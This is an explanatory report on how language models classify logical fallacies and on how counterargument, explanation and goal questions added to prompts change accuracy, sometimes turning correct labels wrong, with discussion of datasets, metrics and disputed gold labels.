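# How counterargument and goal prompts can mislead language models that classify arguments

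## Fallacy classification and the prompts meant to help it

A logical fallacy is an error of reasoning that typically looks like a good argument at first. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) uses the traditional division into formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy breaks the rules of logical structure, whatever its subject. An example is "Greasy food makes Joe sick, Joe is sick, therefore Joe ate greasy food." An informal fallacy has a fault in its content or language, so a reader has to understand the subject and context to see it. According to *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022), its premises are usually irrelevant to the conclusion or insufficient to support it.

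In fallacy classification, a program reads a short text, such as a forum comment or a sentence from a news article, and labels the error in its reasoning, for example as *ad hominem*, an attack on the person instead of the claim. Much of the interest comes from work on misinformation, since a claim can be factually correct and still support its conclusion badly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt the task from written instructions alone, and researchers have tried to improve the answers by adding to those instructions. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) added questions derived from a counterargument to the text, an explanation of the text and a statement of its author's goal. Average accuracy rose, by a great deal on some collections of arguments, but some previously correct answers became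 wrong.

Their running example is the sentence "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks", which they class as a faulty generalization, a claim about a whole group that goes beyond the evidence. The conclusion would follow if Annie is a girl and all girls like Starbucks, but the speaker has no grounds for the claim about all girls. To reach the expected answer, a classifier has to infer that Annie is a girl, identify the claim about all girls as the weak premise, and choose faulty generalization over similar labels such as *ad populum*, the appeal to what most people think.

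### Detecting a fallacy and naming one

In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) distinguish detection in the strict sense, which is deciding whether an argument is fallacious, from classification, which is deciding which fallacy it commits. The phrase "fallacy detection" often covers both tasks, but a program can be good at one and poor at the other.

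*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) illustrates fallacy detection with two sentences about a dead plant. In the first, the plant died because it received no sunlight for two weeks. In the second, it died shortly after the speaker played rock music, so the music must have killed it. Only the second is fallacious, but a program that treats every causal claim as suspect would flag both. When Singh asked two of Meta's Llama models a plain yes-or-no question, they often made this kind of error, flagging between 54 and 74 percent of valid arguments as fallacious. The same models did much better with carefully tuned prompts, so wording matters even when the prompt includes no added reasoning.

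In Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a public competition, entrants could take on detection and classification separately. In detection, they decided whether an argument was fallacious. In classification, they knew the argument was fallacious and had to pick one of eight types. In the organisers' sample entry, a driver concludes that the whole Honda brand is overrated because a friend's Civic died and an old CR-V's transmission failed. The expected answer is hasty generalization, another name for faulty generalization.

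Jeong and colleagues mainly tested how well models identify which fallacy a text contains. Their final classification prompt begins by describing the text as a sentence with a logical fallacy, and their instructions for writing counterarguments, explanations and goals also state that a fallacy is present. They report that four of their five datasets include a "no fallacy" class, but this wording does not fit those items. The sample prompt they print offers five fallacies to choose from but no "none" option. Their results therefore give little guidance on whether added questions would help a model avoid labelling a sound argument as fallacious.

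### The five datasets and their gold labels

The study draws on five existing datasets, which differ a good deal in size and in the kind of writing they hold.

| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROPAGANDA | 12,267 | 16, including "no fallacy" | Sentences from political news articles |
| ARGOTARIO | 1,338 | 6, including "no fallacy" | Questions and answers written by players of a game |
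| LOGIC | 2,449 | 13, all fallacies | Short statements and dialogues from quiz and teaching websites |
| COVID-19 | 154 | 11, including "no fallacy" | Fact-checked news and social media posts about the pandemic |
| CLIMATE | 685 | 11, including "no fallacy" | Passages from fact-checked news articles on climate change |

These counts come from Jeong and colleagues, and other papers report different counts for datasets with the same names. In *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition*, Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) left out every text without a fallacy, which cut PROPAGANDA to about 5,100 examples. Their COVID-19 dataset, however, was larger than the one in the later study. They used 621 fallacious examples from the 1,135 that the dataset's creators had annotated, while Jeong and colleagues had 154 examples in total, including those without a fallacy.

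The COVID-19 dataset is small. Jeong and colleagues do not give the size of its test set, but each accuracy they obtained on it from a single run matches a multiple of one fourteenth to two decimals, which suggests about 14 items. If so, one changed answer moves the accuracy by seven percentage points, and the COVID-19 results are very weak evidence.

Every example comes with a gold label, which the dataset's annotators assigned and which counts as correct. The labeling method differs considerably between datasets. In ARGOTARIO, a player answers a question using a chosen fallacy, and other players guess which fallacy it is. The label is accepted once at least four of them agree with the writer. For PROPAGANDA, annotators labeled fragments of news articles by hand with eighteen propaganda techniques, as described in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu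 and colleagues, 2019). Alhindi and colleagues later kept the fifteen techniques that were fallacies and frequent enough to use, and applied the labels to whole sentences instead of fragments.

Alhindi and colleagues created CLIMATE themselves. Two annotators read each passage alongside comments by climate scientists. Agreement between the annotators was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An expert in argumentation then reviewed every case, including those on which the annotators agreed, and chose the final label. The LOGIC examples come from material for teaching students about fallacies, so most of them are short and simple in structure.

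A gold label is a judgement, and sometimes a debatable one. Jin and colleagues discuss an example in which someone complains that drivers in Richmond are terrible, then asks why everyone in a big city drives like that. The gold label is *ad hominem*. Their classifier predicted faulty generalization, which they count as wrong but reasonable. An expert working with Alhindi and colleagues rechecked 70 PROPAGANDA sentences that their model had misclassified. She agreed with the gold label in 75 percent of them, agreed with the model in 15 percent, and chose another label in the remaining 10 percent. Labels can also be broad. Papadopulos and colleagues found slippery-slope arguments labelled as hasty generalization in LOGIC. These doubts about the labels matter when someone claims that added text "spoiled" an answer, because that is true only if the gold label was the better answer.

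### Accuracy, macro-F1 and two ways of using a model

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the program's answer matches the gold label. It can be high even if the program has learned only the common classes, so researchers usually report macro-F1 as well.

F1 is a score for a single class. It combines precision (of the items to which the program gave this label, the share that deserve it) with recall (of the items that deserve the label, the share that the program found):

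F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a class with six examples counts as much as one with four hundred.

Suppose a test set holds 100 arguments, 90 with the gold label "loaded language" (emotive wording) and 10 with "strawman" (an attack on a distorted version of the opponent's view). A program that always answers "loaded language" has an accuracy of 0.90. Its F1 is 0.95 for loaded language and 0 for strawman, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. A second program gets 80 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 right, and mistakes the rest for the other class. Most people would prefer this program, even though its accuracy is slightly lower, at 0.88. Its F1 scores are 0.93 for loaded language and 0.57 for strawman, so its macro-F1 is 0.75.

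Real datasets are lopsided in this way. In the PROPAGANDA test set of Alhindi and colleagues, loaded language accounts for 416 of 1,038 items and strawman for six. The smaller of their two main models reached 70 percent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 41 on this set. Its F1 was 82 on loaded language and zero on four of the rarer types.

Researchers can use a language model to classify fallacies either zero-shot or after fine-tuning. In zero-shot use, the model receives instructions and the text, usually with a list of permitted labels, but no labelled examples. In fine-tuning, researchers continue training the model on labelled examples until its answers fit them. Fine-tuning a small model often gives good scores on texts like those in the training set. However, according to *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024), a new fallacy or domain requires training again from scratch, and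 the resulting model may be strong on common fallacies but weak on infrequent ones.

Zero-shot classification barely beat random guessing when Jin and colleagues introduced LOGIC in 2022. The best of their five zero-shot models had an F1 of about 14 percent, pooled over all classes, compared with 12 for random guessing and 53 for the best model they fine-tuned in the standard way. The gap has since narrowed. Papadopulos and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-4o only the names of the fallacies and measured an accuracy of 62.7 percent on LOGIC, with an F1 of 57. Jeong and colleagues had used older models, including gpt-4, which reached 40 percent on the same dataset without added questions and 49 percent with them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts. Still, a newer model with a bare prompt did better than an older one with help, and the size of the benefit that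 Jeong and colleagues measured may not carry over to current systems.

### Scaffolds and the trouble with them

In this report, a scaffold is text added to a prompt to guide the model's reasoning about an input. The base prompt contains only the input and the task. The counterarguments, explanations and goals mentioned above can all be used in scaffolds.

The reason to expect these prompts to help is that speakers leave out much of what makes an argument bad. *Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who says that there was a thunderstorm with rain and therefore the homework did not get done. The sentence omits the speaker's goal, which is presumably to excuse the unfinished homework. It also omits the obvious reply that tiredness or distraction might have been the reason, and the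 observation that the storm and the homework may have had nothing to do with each other. If the prompt includes these things, the classifier doesn't have to work them out. In the Annie example, the counterargument is that girls' tastes vary, as everyone's do, which points fairly directly at the faulty premise.

Sourati and colleagues tried this with small fine-tuned models that also looked up similar, already labelled arguments. Without the lookup, their best model had an F1 of 0.599 on LOGIC. Looking up similar arguments raised this to 0.635, and adding counterarguments to the texts raised it to 0.657. The counterarguments therefore added 0.022 of the total 0.058 improvement.

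Gains were much larger on some datasets in the later study, which turned each piece of added text into a question before giving it to the classifier. Zero-shot gpt-4's accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.84 on ARGOTARIO and from 0.18 to 0.78 on CLIMATE. On PROPAGANDA, accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.40 but macro-F1 rose only from 0.19 to 0.20, so most of the accuracy gain there probably came from the common classes.

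These are averages over whole test sets, but a user cares about the argument at hand. Jeong and colleagues report one case in which the added questions clearly helped. Asked whether television is effective in building children's minds, somebody replies that the questioner had better get a job. With the base prompt, gpt-4 labeled this a red herring, a diversion to an irrelevant issue, but with any one of the three questions added, it gave the gold label, *ad hominem*. They also report two cases in which gpt-4 gave the gold label with the base prompt but a wrong one when any of the questions was added. Their explanation is that a question helps when it directs the model to the core of the argument's logic, and can hurt when it fails to do so or brings in something extraneous.

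The same procedure wrote the good and bad questions, without access to the gold labels needed to tell them apart. A rise in accuracy does not show how often the questions turn correct answers into wrong ones, because it reflects only the number of answers corrected minus the number made wrong.

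## How counterargument, explanation and goal questions are made and used

The counterarguments, goals and explanations that Jeong and colleagues use come from a classifier that Sourati and colleagues built in 2023. That classifier used case-based reasoning, an old artificial intelligence method in which a program handles a new problem by finding a similar one that somebody has already solved. The solved problems were arguments with known labels, and the added text helped the program decide which of them resembled the new argument. Jeong and colleagues dropped the search for similar arguments and gave the added text directly to a large language model, in the form of questions.

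### Looking up similar arguments

Two arguments about the same subject often commit different fallacies. The 2023 study's test set includes the claim that people who don't support a proposed minimum wage increase hate the poor. Its gold label is fallacy of extension, an attack on an exaggerated version of the opponent's position. When the program compared plain texts, it found a sentence about a candidate who wants to raise the minimum wage but isn't smart enough to run a business. That sentence had the same subject but a different fallacy, and the classifier wrongly labeled the claim *ad hominem*. When each argument came with a counterargument, the program instead found a case whose counterargument was that an issue often has several sides, and the classifier chose the correct label.

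Sourati and colleagues added such text to the new argument and to every argument in the database:

R(c, r) = c ⊕ r(c)

Here c is the argument, r is the kind of text to add, r(c) is the text of that kind written about c, and ⊕ means joining the two end to end. The four kinds tested are counterarguments, goals, explanations and structure. Structure is the argument with its content words replaced by letters, so the thunderstorm sentence becomes "There was an X with Y therefore I did not do Z."

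A language model then turned each enriched argument into a list of numbers, and the program retrieved the labelled argument whose numbers were closest to those of the new one. It measured closeness by cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u and v are the two lists, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths as vectors. The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Finally, a fine-tuned classifier read both arguments and chose a label. It worked best with a single retrieved argument, and additional ones lowered its scores.

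OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote the first examples of added text from short instructions, such as "Express the goal of the argument", followed by the argument. For explanations, the instruction was to analyze the argument. The researchers proofread five examples of each kind and made sure that none mentioned the fallacy. They wrote the five structure examples by hand. Codex, another OpenAI model, then imitated these examples to produce the rest.

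The results on LOGIC depended on the kind of text and on the model that the researchers fine-tuned. These are F1 scores, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size:

| Text used for each argument | ELECTRA | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument only | 0.635 | 0.619 | 0.596 |
| With counterargument | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| With goal | 0.621 | 0.619 | 0.596 |
| With structure | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.611 |
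| With explanation | 0.578 | 0.559 | 0.532 |

Counterarguments produced the best score overall, but only ELECTRA gained much from them. None of the additions improved RoBERTa's score over the plain argument. Explanations lowered the scores of all three models by about 0.06 each.

The explanations seem to have misled the classifier by affecting which arguments were retrieved. With ELECTRA, the classifier gave the retrieved argument's label as its answer 45 percent of the time when explanations were used, compared with 22 percent for counterarguments. But the label of an argument retrieved with explanations was correct only 28 percent of the time. A typical explanation was that a claim lacked sufficient evidence, which is true of many fallacies, so arguments with different faults looked alike. For the sentence "The house is white; therefore it must be big", the program retrieved a generalization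 about people who drive big cars. The classifier then answered faulty generalization, although the gold label was fallacy of logic.

The best addition also varied with the fallacy. Counterarguments gave the highest F1 in five of the thirteen classes, including appeal to emotion, where they raised it from 0.596 to 0.723. The argument alone did best in another five, including *ad hominem*, where counterarguments lowered F1 from 0.825 to 0.781. Structure was best in the remaining three. Some classes are very small (equivocation has seven test items), so the ranking within any one class is uncertain, but an addition that helps on average can evidently lower F1 on particular kinds of argument.

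### From a text to a label in four steps

In the zero-shot version of the method that Jeong and colleagues developed, a language model performs every step in classifying a text such as "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks." It writes a counterargument, an explanation and a goal for the text, turns each of these augmentations into a guiding question, measures its confidence in a label given each question, and then classifies the text using all three questions.

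**Writing the augmentations.** An augmentation is a counterargument to the text, an explanation of it or a statement of its author's goal. In symbols,

aₖ = G(x, L, k)

where x is the text, L is the list of possible fallacies, k is the kind of augmentation, and G is the model that writes it. The instruction tells the model that the text "contains one of the following logical fallacies" and then lists them. For the Starbucks sentence, the counterargument is that girls' tastes vary. An explanation might point out that the speaker has no evidence about all girls and applies the claim to Annie anyway. A goal statement might say that the speaker wants to convince the listener that Annie likes Starbucks.

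The generator doesn't see the gold label, but it can choose a likely one from the list and write an augmentation that fits it without naming it. The augmentation then passes that guess to the classifier, whether it is right or wrong. This is a considerable change from 2023, when the instructions to ChatGPT did not mention fallacies at all. The change probably matters most for explanations, because explaining a text known to be fallacious is close to diagnosing the fallacy.

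**Turning them into guiding questions.** The model next rewrites each augmentation as a question about whether it holds in the context of the argument:

qₖ = H(x, aₖ)

H is the rewriting step and qₖ is the resulting question, which the original paper calls a query. The counterargument about tastes could become a question about whether the sentence allows for girls who dislike Starbucks. The explanation could become one about whether the speaker offers evidence for the claim about all girls, and the goal could become one about whether the given reason is enough to show that Annie likes Starbucks.

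A question leaves the classifier some room to reach a different conclusion, while a bare augmentation, which Jeong and colleagues also tested, is an assertion. But a question still directs attention. Asking whether the speaker has evidence about all girls points to the generalization, and asking about Starbucks's popularity would point to *ad populum*.

**Computing the confidence scores.** The classifier now reads the text with one guiding question at a time. A language model produces words in pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding logarithms gives the same ordering as multiplying probabilities and is easier for a computer to handle, so the confidence score is

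sₖ = max over y in L of [log P(y₁ | x, qₖ) + log P(y₂ | x, qₖ, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, qₖ, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where y is a label from the list, y₁ to yₙ are its tokens, and P is the probability that the model assigns to a token given everything before it. "Max" means that only the most likely label counts. A score is never above zero, and scores closer to zero mean greater confidence.

As an invented example, suppose each label has two tokens. With the explanation question, the most likely label is faulty generalization, and its tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. The score is log 0.90 + log 0.95 = −0.16, using natural logarithms, which gives the label a probability of about 0.86. With the goal question, the same label has token probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90 and a score of −0.46. With the counterargument question, the most likely label is *ad populum*, with token probabilities of 0.55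 and 0.90 and a score of −0.70. From highest score to lowest, the order is therefore explanation, goal, counterargument.

In this example, two questions lead to one label and the third leads to another, but the scores do not reflect this disagreement or whether a label is correct. If the counterargument question had made the model almost certain of *ad populum*, that question would have ranked first. A smaller problem is that labels with more tokens tend to score lower, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

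**Classifying with all three questions.** The final prompt contains the text, the list of fallacies, the three guiding questions and their order of confidence. Showing the questions together with this order is called prompt ranking. The answer is

ŷ = the label y in L that the model finds most likely, given x, q₍₁₎, q₍₂₎ and q₍₃₎

where q₍₁₎ is the question with the highest confidence score and q₍₃₎ the one with the lowest. For the Starbucks sentence, the expected answer is faulty generalization. The classifier sees the order but not the scores behind it, so it can't tell a clear winner from a near tie. Label probabilities of 0.86, 0.63 and 0.50 produce the same ranking as 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84.

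If each stage is a separate request, classifying one text takes ten requests: three for augmentations, three for questions, three for scores and one for the final label. The base prompt takes only one. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the extra processing, regardless of what the questions contain.

### Questions about a text and questions about a fallacy

A model writes the counterarguments, explanations and goals, with no human editing. *Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) wrongly says that people must curate all three for each statement, and that this limits the procedure's use on a large scale. The practical concern is instead that nobody checks a question before it goes to the classifier.

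Wang and colleagues broke the descriptions of 232 fallacies into yes-or-no questions, each with an expected answer. Language models drafted the questions, and the researchers reviewed them in three rounds. To classify a statement, a model goes through the questions for each fallacy and returns the first fallacy for which all its answers match the expected ones. This method and a variant that also used a graph of related fallacies improved results over a prompt that gave descriptions and logical forms of all the fallacies. The improvements were up to 20.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 percent for GPT-4o.

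Because those questions are written for a fallacy rather than a particular text, a person can check them once and use them on any number of texts. The method of Jeong and colleagues uses three new questions for each text. These can mention details such as Annie and Starbucks, which a general question about hasty generalization cannot, but each new set might include questions that are wrong or irrelevant.

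### How much accuracy rose

Jeong and colleagues compared their method with the base prompt, an instruction to reason step by step, and a prompt that defined the fallacies. Step-by-step prompting is a useful comparison because it also makes the model write more before it answers, but without prescribing a counterargument, explanation or goal. Jeong and colleagues report substantial improvements over earlier methods across 29 types of fallacy.

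Zero-shot gpt-4's accuracy rose on each of the four larger datasets. For a rough comparison, the last column of the table below shows the accuracy Alhindi and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning T5-3B, a much smaller model, on labelled examples from all five datasets.

| Dataset | gpt-4, base prompt | gpt-4, guiding questions added | T5-3B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGOTARIO | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
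| PROPAGANDA | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| LOGIC | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| CLIMATE | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

On LOGIC and PROPAGANDA, the questions helped gpt-4 modestly, but it still got about half of the LOGIC items and 60 percent of the PROPAGANDA items wrong and remained far behind the fine-tuned T5-3B. On ARGOTARIO and CLIMATE, the questions removed more than half of gpt-4's errors, and it scored well above T5-3B. T5-3B was not tested on the "no fallacy" items, so small differences between the last two columns mean little, but most of the differences are large.

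An average over the four datasets would mostly reflect CLIMATE, where accuracy rose by 0.60 to 0.78. That rise is hard to explain. Chance alone would not produce it, even on a test set of only fifty items. It also doesn't look like the effect of gpt-4 recalling labels from its training, since that should have helped with the base prompt too, where gpt-4 did only about twice as well as random guessing among eleven labels. The final accuracy is surprisingly high because even the human annotators agreed only moderately on these passages. The gains on LOGIC and PROPAGANDA are a safer guide to how the method would perform on a new collection of arguments.

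The method's largest zero-shot gain in F1 was on CLIMATE, and it has been reported as both 0.57 and 0.60. The published abstract by Jeong and colleagues gives 0.57, while the abstract in the preprint and the university record gives 0.60. With gpt-4, macro-F1 on CLIMATE was 0.11 with the base prompt, 0.14 with definitions and 0.71 with the guiding questions, so the gain was 0.60 over the base prompt and 0.57 over definitions. The 0.57 figure is fairer to quote because it uses the stronger of these two baselines. The method can also be combined with fine-tuning, where the largest gain in F1 was 0.45.

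Definitions help little in other studies too. When Papadopulos and colleagues added them to a bare list of fallacy names on LOGIC, the accuracy of six newer models changed by between −0.5 and +3.3 percentage points. A large language model's training data presumably included many definitions of *ad hominem* already, but the model still lacks an interpretation of the particular text. This is some reason to expect text-specific questions to help more than definitions.

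### Which question helped most

In tests by Jeong and colleagues, the guiding question made from the explanation helped most, followed by the goal question and then the counterargument question, though the order differed for some classes of fallacy. This nearly reverses the 2023 result, in which counterarguments produced the best score and explanations made performance worse.

Both results can be right because the two studies used explanations differently. In the 2023 study, an explanation influenced which labelled argument the program retrieved, and vague wording led it to the wrong one. In the later method, a model that has been told to expect a fallacy from a list explains the text being classified, and nothing is retrieved. A remark too general for finding a similar argument, such as that a claim about a whole group lacks evidence, can still give a classifier what it needs to choose between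 faulty generalization and *ad populum*.

An experiment by Alhindi and colleagues also suggests that the placement of an explanation matters. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, one or two labelled examples of each fallacy before asking it to classify a new text. Adding a sentence to each example to explain why its label was suitable raised accuracy from 45 to 47 percent on ARGOTARIO but lowered it on the other four datasets, most of all on PROPAGANDA, where it fell from 19 to 13 percent. These explanations were about the examples, so GPT-3 still had to work out what was wrong with the new text. GPT-3 was also a much weaker model than gpt-4, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the weaker model from that of where the explanations were placed.

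With the Llama models that Jeong and colleagues tested, the explanation question alone often beat prompt ranking. In those cases, adding the other two questions and ranking by confidence required seven more requests and lowered the score. One possible reason is that these models handled several lines of thought in one prompt less well. Another is that the counterargument and goal questions were poorer and made the explanation question less effective. The case for the full procedure is therefore weaker than the case for adding an explanation question, and it makes sense to try that question alone first.

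### The age of the models

The OpenAI models in the study, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, both date from March 2023. gpt-4o is not the only newer model that outperforms gpt-4 on LOGIC. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the six models that Papadopulos and colleagues tested, also did so, reaching 55.8 percent with only a list of fallacy names. Newer models therefore make fewer of the mistakes that the questions were meant to correct, and they give more correct answers that the questions could turn into wrong ones.

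Other kinds of added text can still help newer models. Papadopulos and colleagues had one model explain why each LOGIC training example deserved its gold label, and another condense the examples and explanations into a few reusable patterns for each fallacy. One pattern for red herring describes a shift from the original issue to an irrelevant topic. Adding the patterns to the prompt raised accuracy on LOGIC for all six models, including gpt-4o, which rose from 62.7 to 73.2 percent. The model that wrote the explanations was given the gold labels of the training examples, an advantage that the explanations of Jeong and colleagues lacked. The patterns can therefore convey how the LOGIC annotators used each label, including their habit of labeling slippery-slope arguments as hasty generalization. A model could not learn this from the test sentence alone.

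## Cases in which the added questions turned a right answer wrong

Jeong and colleagues present three examples in which gpt-4 changed its answer when given a guiding question. The change corrected a mistake in one example and turned a right answer wrong in the other two. gpt-4 received the counterargument, explanation and goal questions separately, and in each example all three led to the same new label.

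| Example | Gold label | Answer with the base prompt | Answer with any one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | *ad hominem* | red herring | *ad hominem* |
| Lending | *ad hominem* | *ad hominem* | faulty generalization |
| Drought | false causality | false causality | cherry picking |

### The texts and their questions

The television text, an exchange about children's minds with the reply "get a job", almost certainly comes from ARGOTARIO. Alhindi and colleagues print the same question from that dataset with another player's reply, which dismisses all television shows because of *The Bachelor*. Red herring was a reasonable answer because "get a job" does change the subject, but *ad hominem* is more exact because the reply does so by attacking the questioner. The guiding questions led gpt-4 to focus on the personal attack, and it switched to the gold label.

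In the lending example, gpt-4 first gave the gold label, *ad hominem*. It answered *faulty generalization* instead when the prompt included any one of the added questions. The counterargument question brought up social stereotypes. The explanation and goal questions were in effect about whether the reasoning was fallacious, and gave no indication of what was wrong with it.

The drought text comes from a 2019 opinion piece by the economist Ross McKitrick in the Canadian newspaper *Financial Post*. In its two sentences, McKitrick denies that there is any trend in global droughts and states that cold snaps in the United States are down "but, unexpectedly, so are heatwaves". The counterargument question brought in differences between regions. The explanation and goal questions asked about the fallacy itself, although the instructions for writing guiding questions say not to ask for it directly.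 With these questions added, gpt-4 changed its answer from false causality, the gold label, to cherry picking, which means selecting the evidence that suits a position and ignoring the rest.

### What the authors' diagnosis explains

Jeong and colleagues write that in both failures the counterargument question introduced an unrelated topic, social stereotypes in one case and regional differences in the other. They say the explanation and goal questions only confirmed that some fallacy was present, which did not help gpt-4 decide which fallacy it was.

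The goal questions in these examples therefore failed because they had no useful content. A goal question could also fail by changing the subject, for instance by getting a model to judge a speaker's motives instead of the reasoning, but that did not happen here.

Unrelated topics can't be the whole cause, because the questions without one produced the same wrong labels. In the lending example, the explanation and goal questions didn't bring up stereotypes, but they also changed gpt-4's answer to faulty generalization.

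Emptiness is also an odd explanation for harm, because an empty question gives a model no reason to change its answer. That would explain why a wrong answer stayed wrong, but in both of these cases gpt-4 already had the right answer. The classification prompt had already described the text as fallacious, so a question confirming this added no information.

Before any question was added, gpt-4 may have given *ad hominem* and faulty generalization nearly equal probabilities, for example 0.45 and 0.42. Almost any additional text might then have moved faulty generalization into first place. This would explain why all three questions led to the same label, and it would mean that their content mattered little. The predicted labels alone do not show how close the two probabilities were.

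Another possibility is that the model that wrote the augmentations read the lending text as a faulty generalization. All three augmentations could then favour that label, and so could the questions made from them. This explanation fits less well with the claim that two of the three questions were empty, although a question's wording may favour one label without stating anything definite.

### Disputing a claim and naming a faulty inference

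A good counterargument can be a poor guide to which fallacy an argument contains. A counterargument normally disputes whether something is true, while a fallacy label describes what is wrong with the step from the reasons to the conclusion.

In the Starbucks example, the counterargument and the explanation happen to point to the same fallacy, faulty generalization, because the counterargument disputes the faulty claim.

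A counterargument to an *ad hominem* can direct attention to the wrong fault. Take an invented example: "Sam says the bank's lending terms are unfair, but Sam is a student, and students know nothing about money." The natural counterargument is that some students know a good deal about money. That is true, and it makes the remark look like a faulty generalization about students. But even if students did know nothing about money, the bank's terms could still be unfair, and the speaker would still have attacked Sam without discussing them.

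Something like this may have happened in the lending example. If so, "unrelated topic" describes the problem in a slightly misleading way, because a counterargument can stay on the subject and still dispute the wrong thing. Sourati and colleagues measured a drop in F1 on *ad hominem* with counterarguments, which weakly supports this, but they used the added text to look up similar arguments, so the cause may have been different there.

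The television reply is different because it hardly makes a claim that anyone could dispute. "Get a job" is an instruction, so almost the only possible objection is that it insults the questioner and doesn't answer the question about television. That objection already describes the fallacy. This would explain why a counterargument question helped in that case, but with one example, this is only a plausible guess.

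The difference between a claim and an inference may be one cause of the counterargument failures, but it doesn't explain why the explanation and goal questions failed too. An explanation is supposed to describe the inference, so a good one should avoid the problem.

### Questions that almost name a label

Some words in a guiding question nearly name a label. "Personal attack" is almost a definition of *ad hominem*, and "stereotype" suggests a claim about a whole group, and therefore faulty generalization. A question can use such words and still follow the instruction not to ask for the fallacy directly.

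If the mention of stereotypes acted as a cue for the label faulty generalization, that would explain why gpt-4 chose this label in the lending example. If the mention had only distracted gpt-4 with an unrelated topic, the model would have had no particular reason to choose that label over the others available.

It also makes the television example less impressive. A question that mentions a personal attack may help because it draws attention to the structure of the exchange, or because it practically supplies the answer. In the second case, the model that wrote the question has done most of the classification before the classifier reads it. Such a cue improves the answer when that model is right, but can turn a correct answer wrong when it is mistaken. The same mechanism could then explain both the television success and the lending failure. This applies only to questions that contain a cue,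 and a question asking whether some fallacy is present contains none.

### Whether cherry picking was a mistake

The drought example counts as a failure only if false causality was the better answer, which is doubtful. The text almost certainly comes from CLIMATE, whose passages are drawn from articles that climate scientists reviewed for the fact-checking organisation now called Science Feedback. Science Feedback's review of McKitrick's article, *Financial Post commentary jumps to unsupported conclusions*, contains the same two sentences, followed by scientists' comments like those the CLIMATE annotators saw.

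One reviewer, Marlene Klockmann, accepted the two sentences for the region they described but objected that they did not hold "in other regions of the world". Commenting on the sentences just before them, she cited a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that heatwaves had likely become more frequent in large parts of Europe, Asia and Australia. Another reviewer, Andreas Prein, wrote that the article "subjectively selects examples that support its message", which is nearly the definition of cherry picking that Alhindi and colleagues give for this dataset.

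Regional differences also matter for the sentence about droughts. In *Absence and Evidence*, a reply to the same opinion piece, Tobis (2019) points out that climate scientists expect and observe more precipitation at higher latitudes and less in the dry subtropics. These changes can cancel out in a global average, leaving no overall trend. The topic that Jeong and colleagues call unrelated is therefore the missing evidence a reader needs to recognise the passage as selective.

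The gold label, false causality, is harder to explain. The definitions that Alhindi and colleagues list for CLIMATE cover three mistakes: overlooking a third factor that causes both of two things, reversing cause and effect, and assuming that one event caused another because it came first. The two sentences make no causal claim. In the original article, however, McKitrick later concludes that there is no solid connection between climate change and the major indicators of extreme weather. An annotator who had that conclusion in mind could reasonably think he was wrong to treat the absence of a visible trend as proof that there is no causal link. Even that error would not fit the definitions, because they describe wrongly asserting a causal link and McKitrick denies one.

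A third label, hasty generalization, is also defensible. Tobis objects to drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few observations and compares it to deciding that all cows are black after seeing several black ones.

The case for cherry picking is limited because the scientists were judging the article's accuracy rather than choosing a fallacy, and Prein's remark concerns the whole article. The expert who chose the gold labels may also have had a good reason for this one. Still, cherry picking, gpt-4's revised answer, fits the published definitions better than its original answer, so the drought example is poor evidence that the questions did any harm.

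Cherry picking is also a reasonable default guess for texts of this kind. It is the most common fallacy in CLIMATE, where Alhindi and colleagues counted it in 105 of the 477 fallacious passages, compared with 60 for all causal errors combined. Skeptical Science's *New Publication*, a summary of 2026 research on false claims about climate change, also ranks it as one of the two most common fallacies. A model trained on many arguments about the climate might choose it whenever no other label seemed more likely.

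### How often annotators disagree

Such disputes are normal in fallacy research, and the moderate agreement between the CLIMATE annotators is typical. *MAFALDA* (2023) lists results from several earlier projects, including one with agreement between 0.46 and 0.60 and another with an overall figure of 0.515, which varied from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the fallacy. The projects used somewhat different statistics, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The main exception on the list is a project whose annotators had to recognise only *ad hominem* and reached 0.79. The *ad hominem* labels in the television and lending examples are therefore probably more reliable than the label in the drought example.

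*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) explains that low agreement could reflect careless annotators, unclear guidelines or a text that allows several readings. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025) tried to separate these causes. Two experts labelled texts independently, discussed every difference, and corrected only those that came from errors or lapses of attention. Where they still disagreed, the researchers kept both answers in the data. CLIMATE has only one final label for each passage, so any second defensible label was lost.

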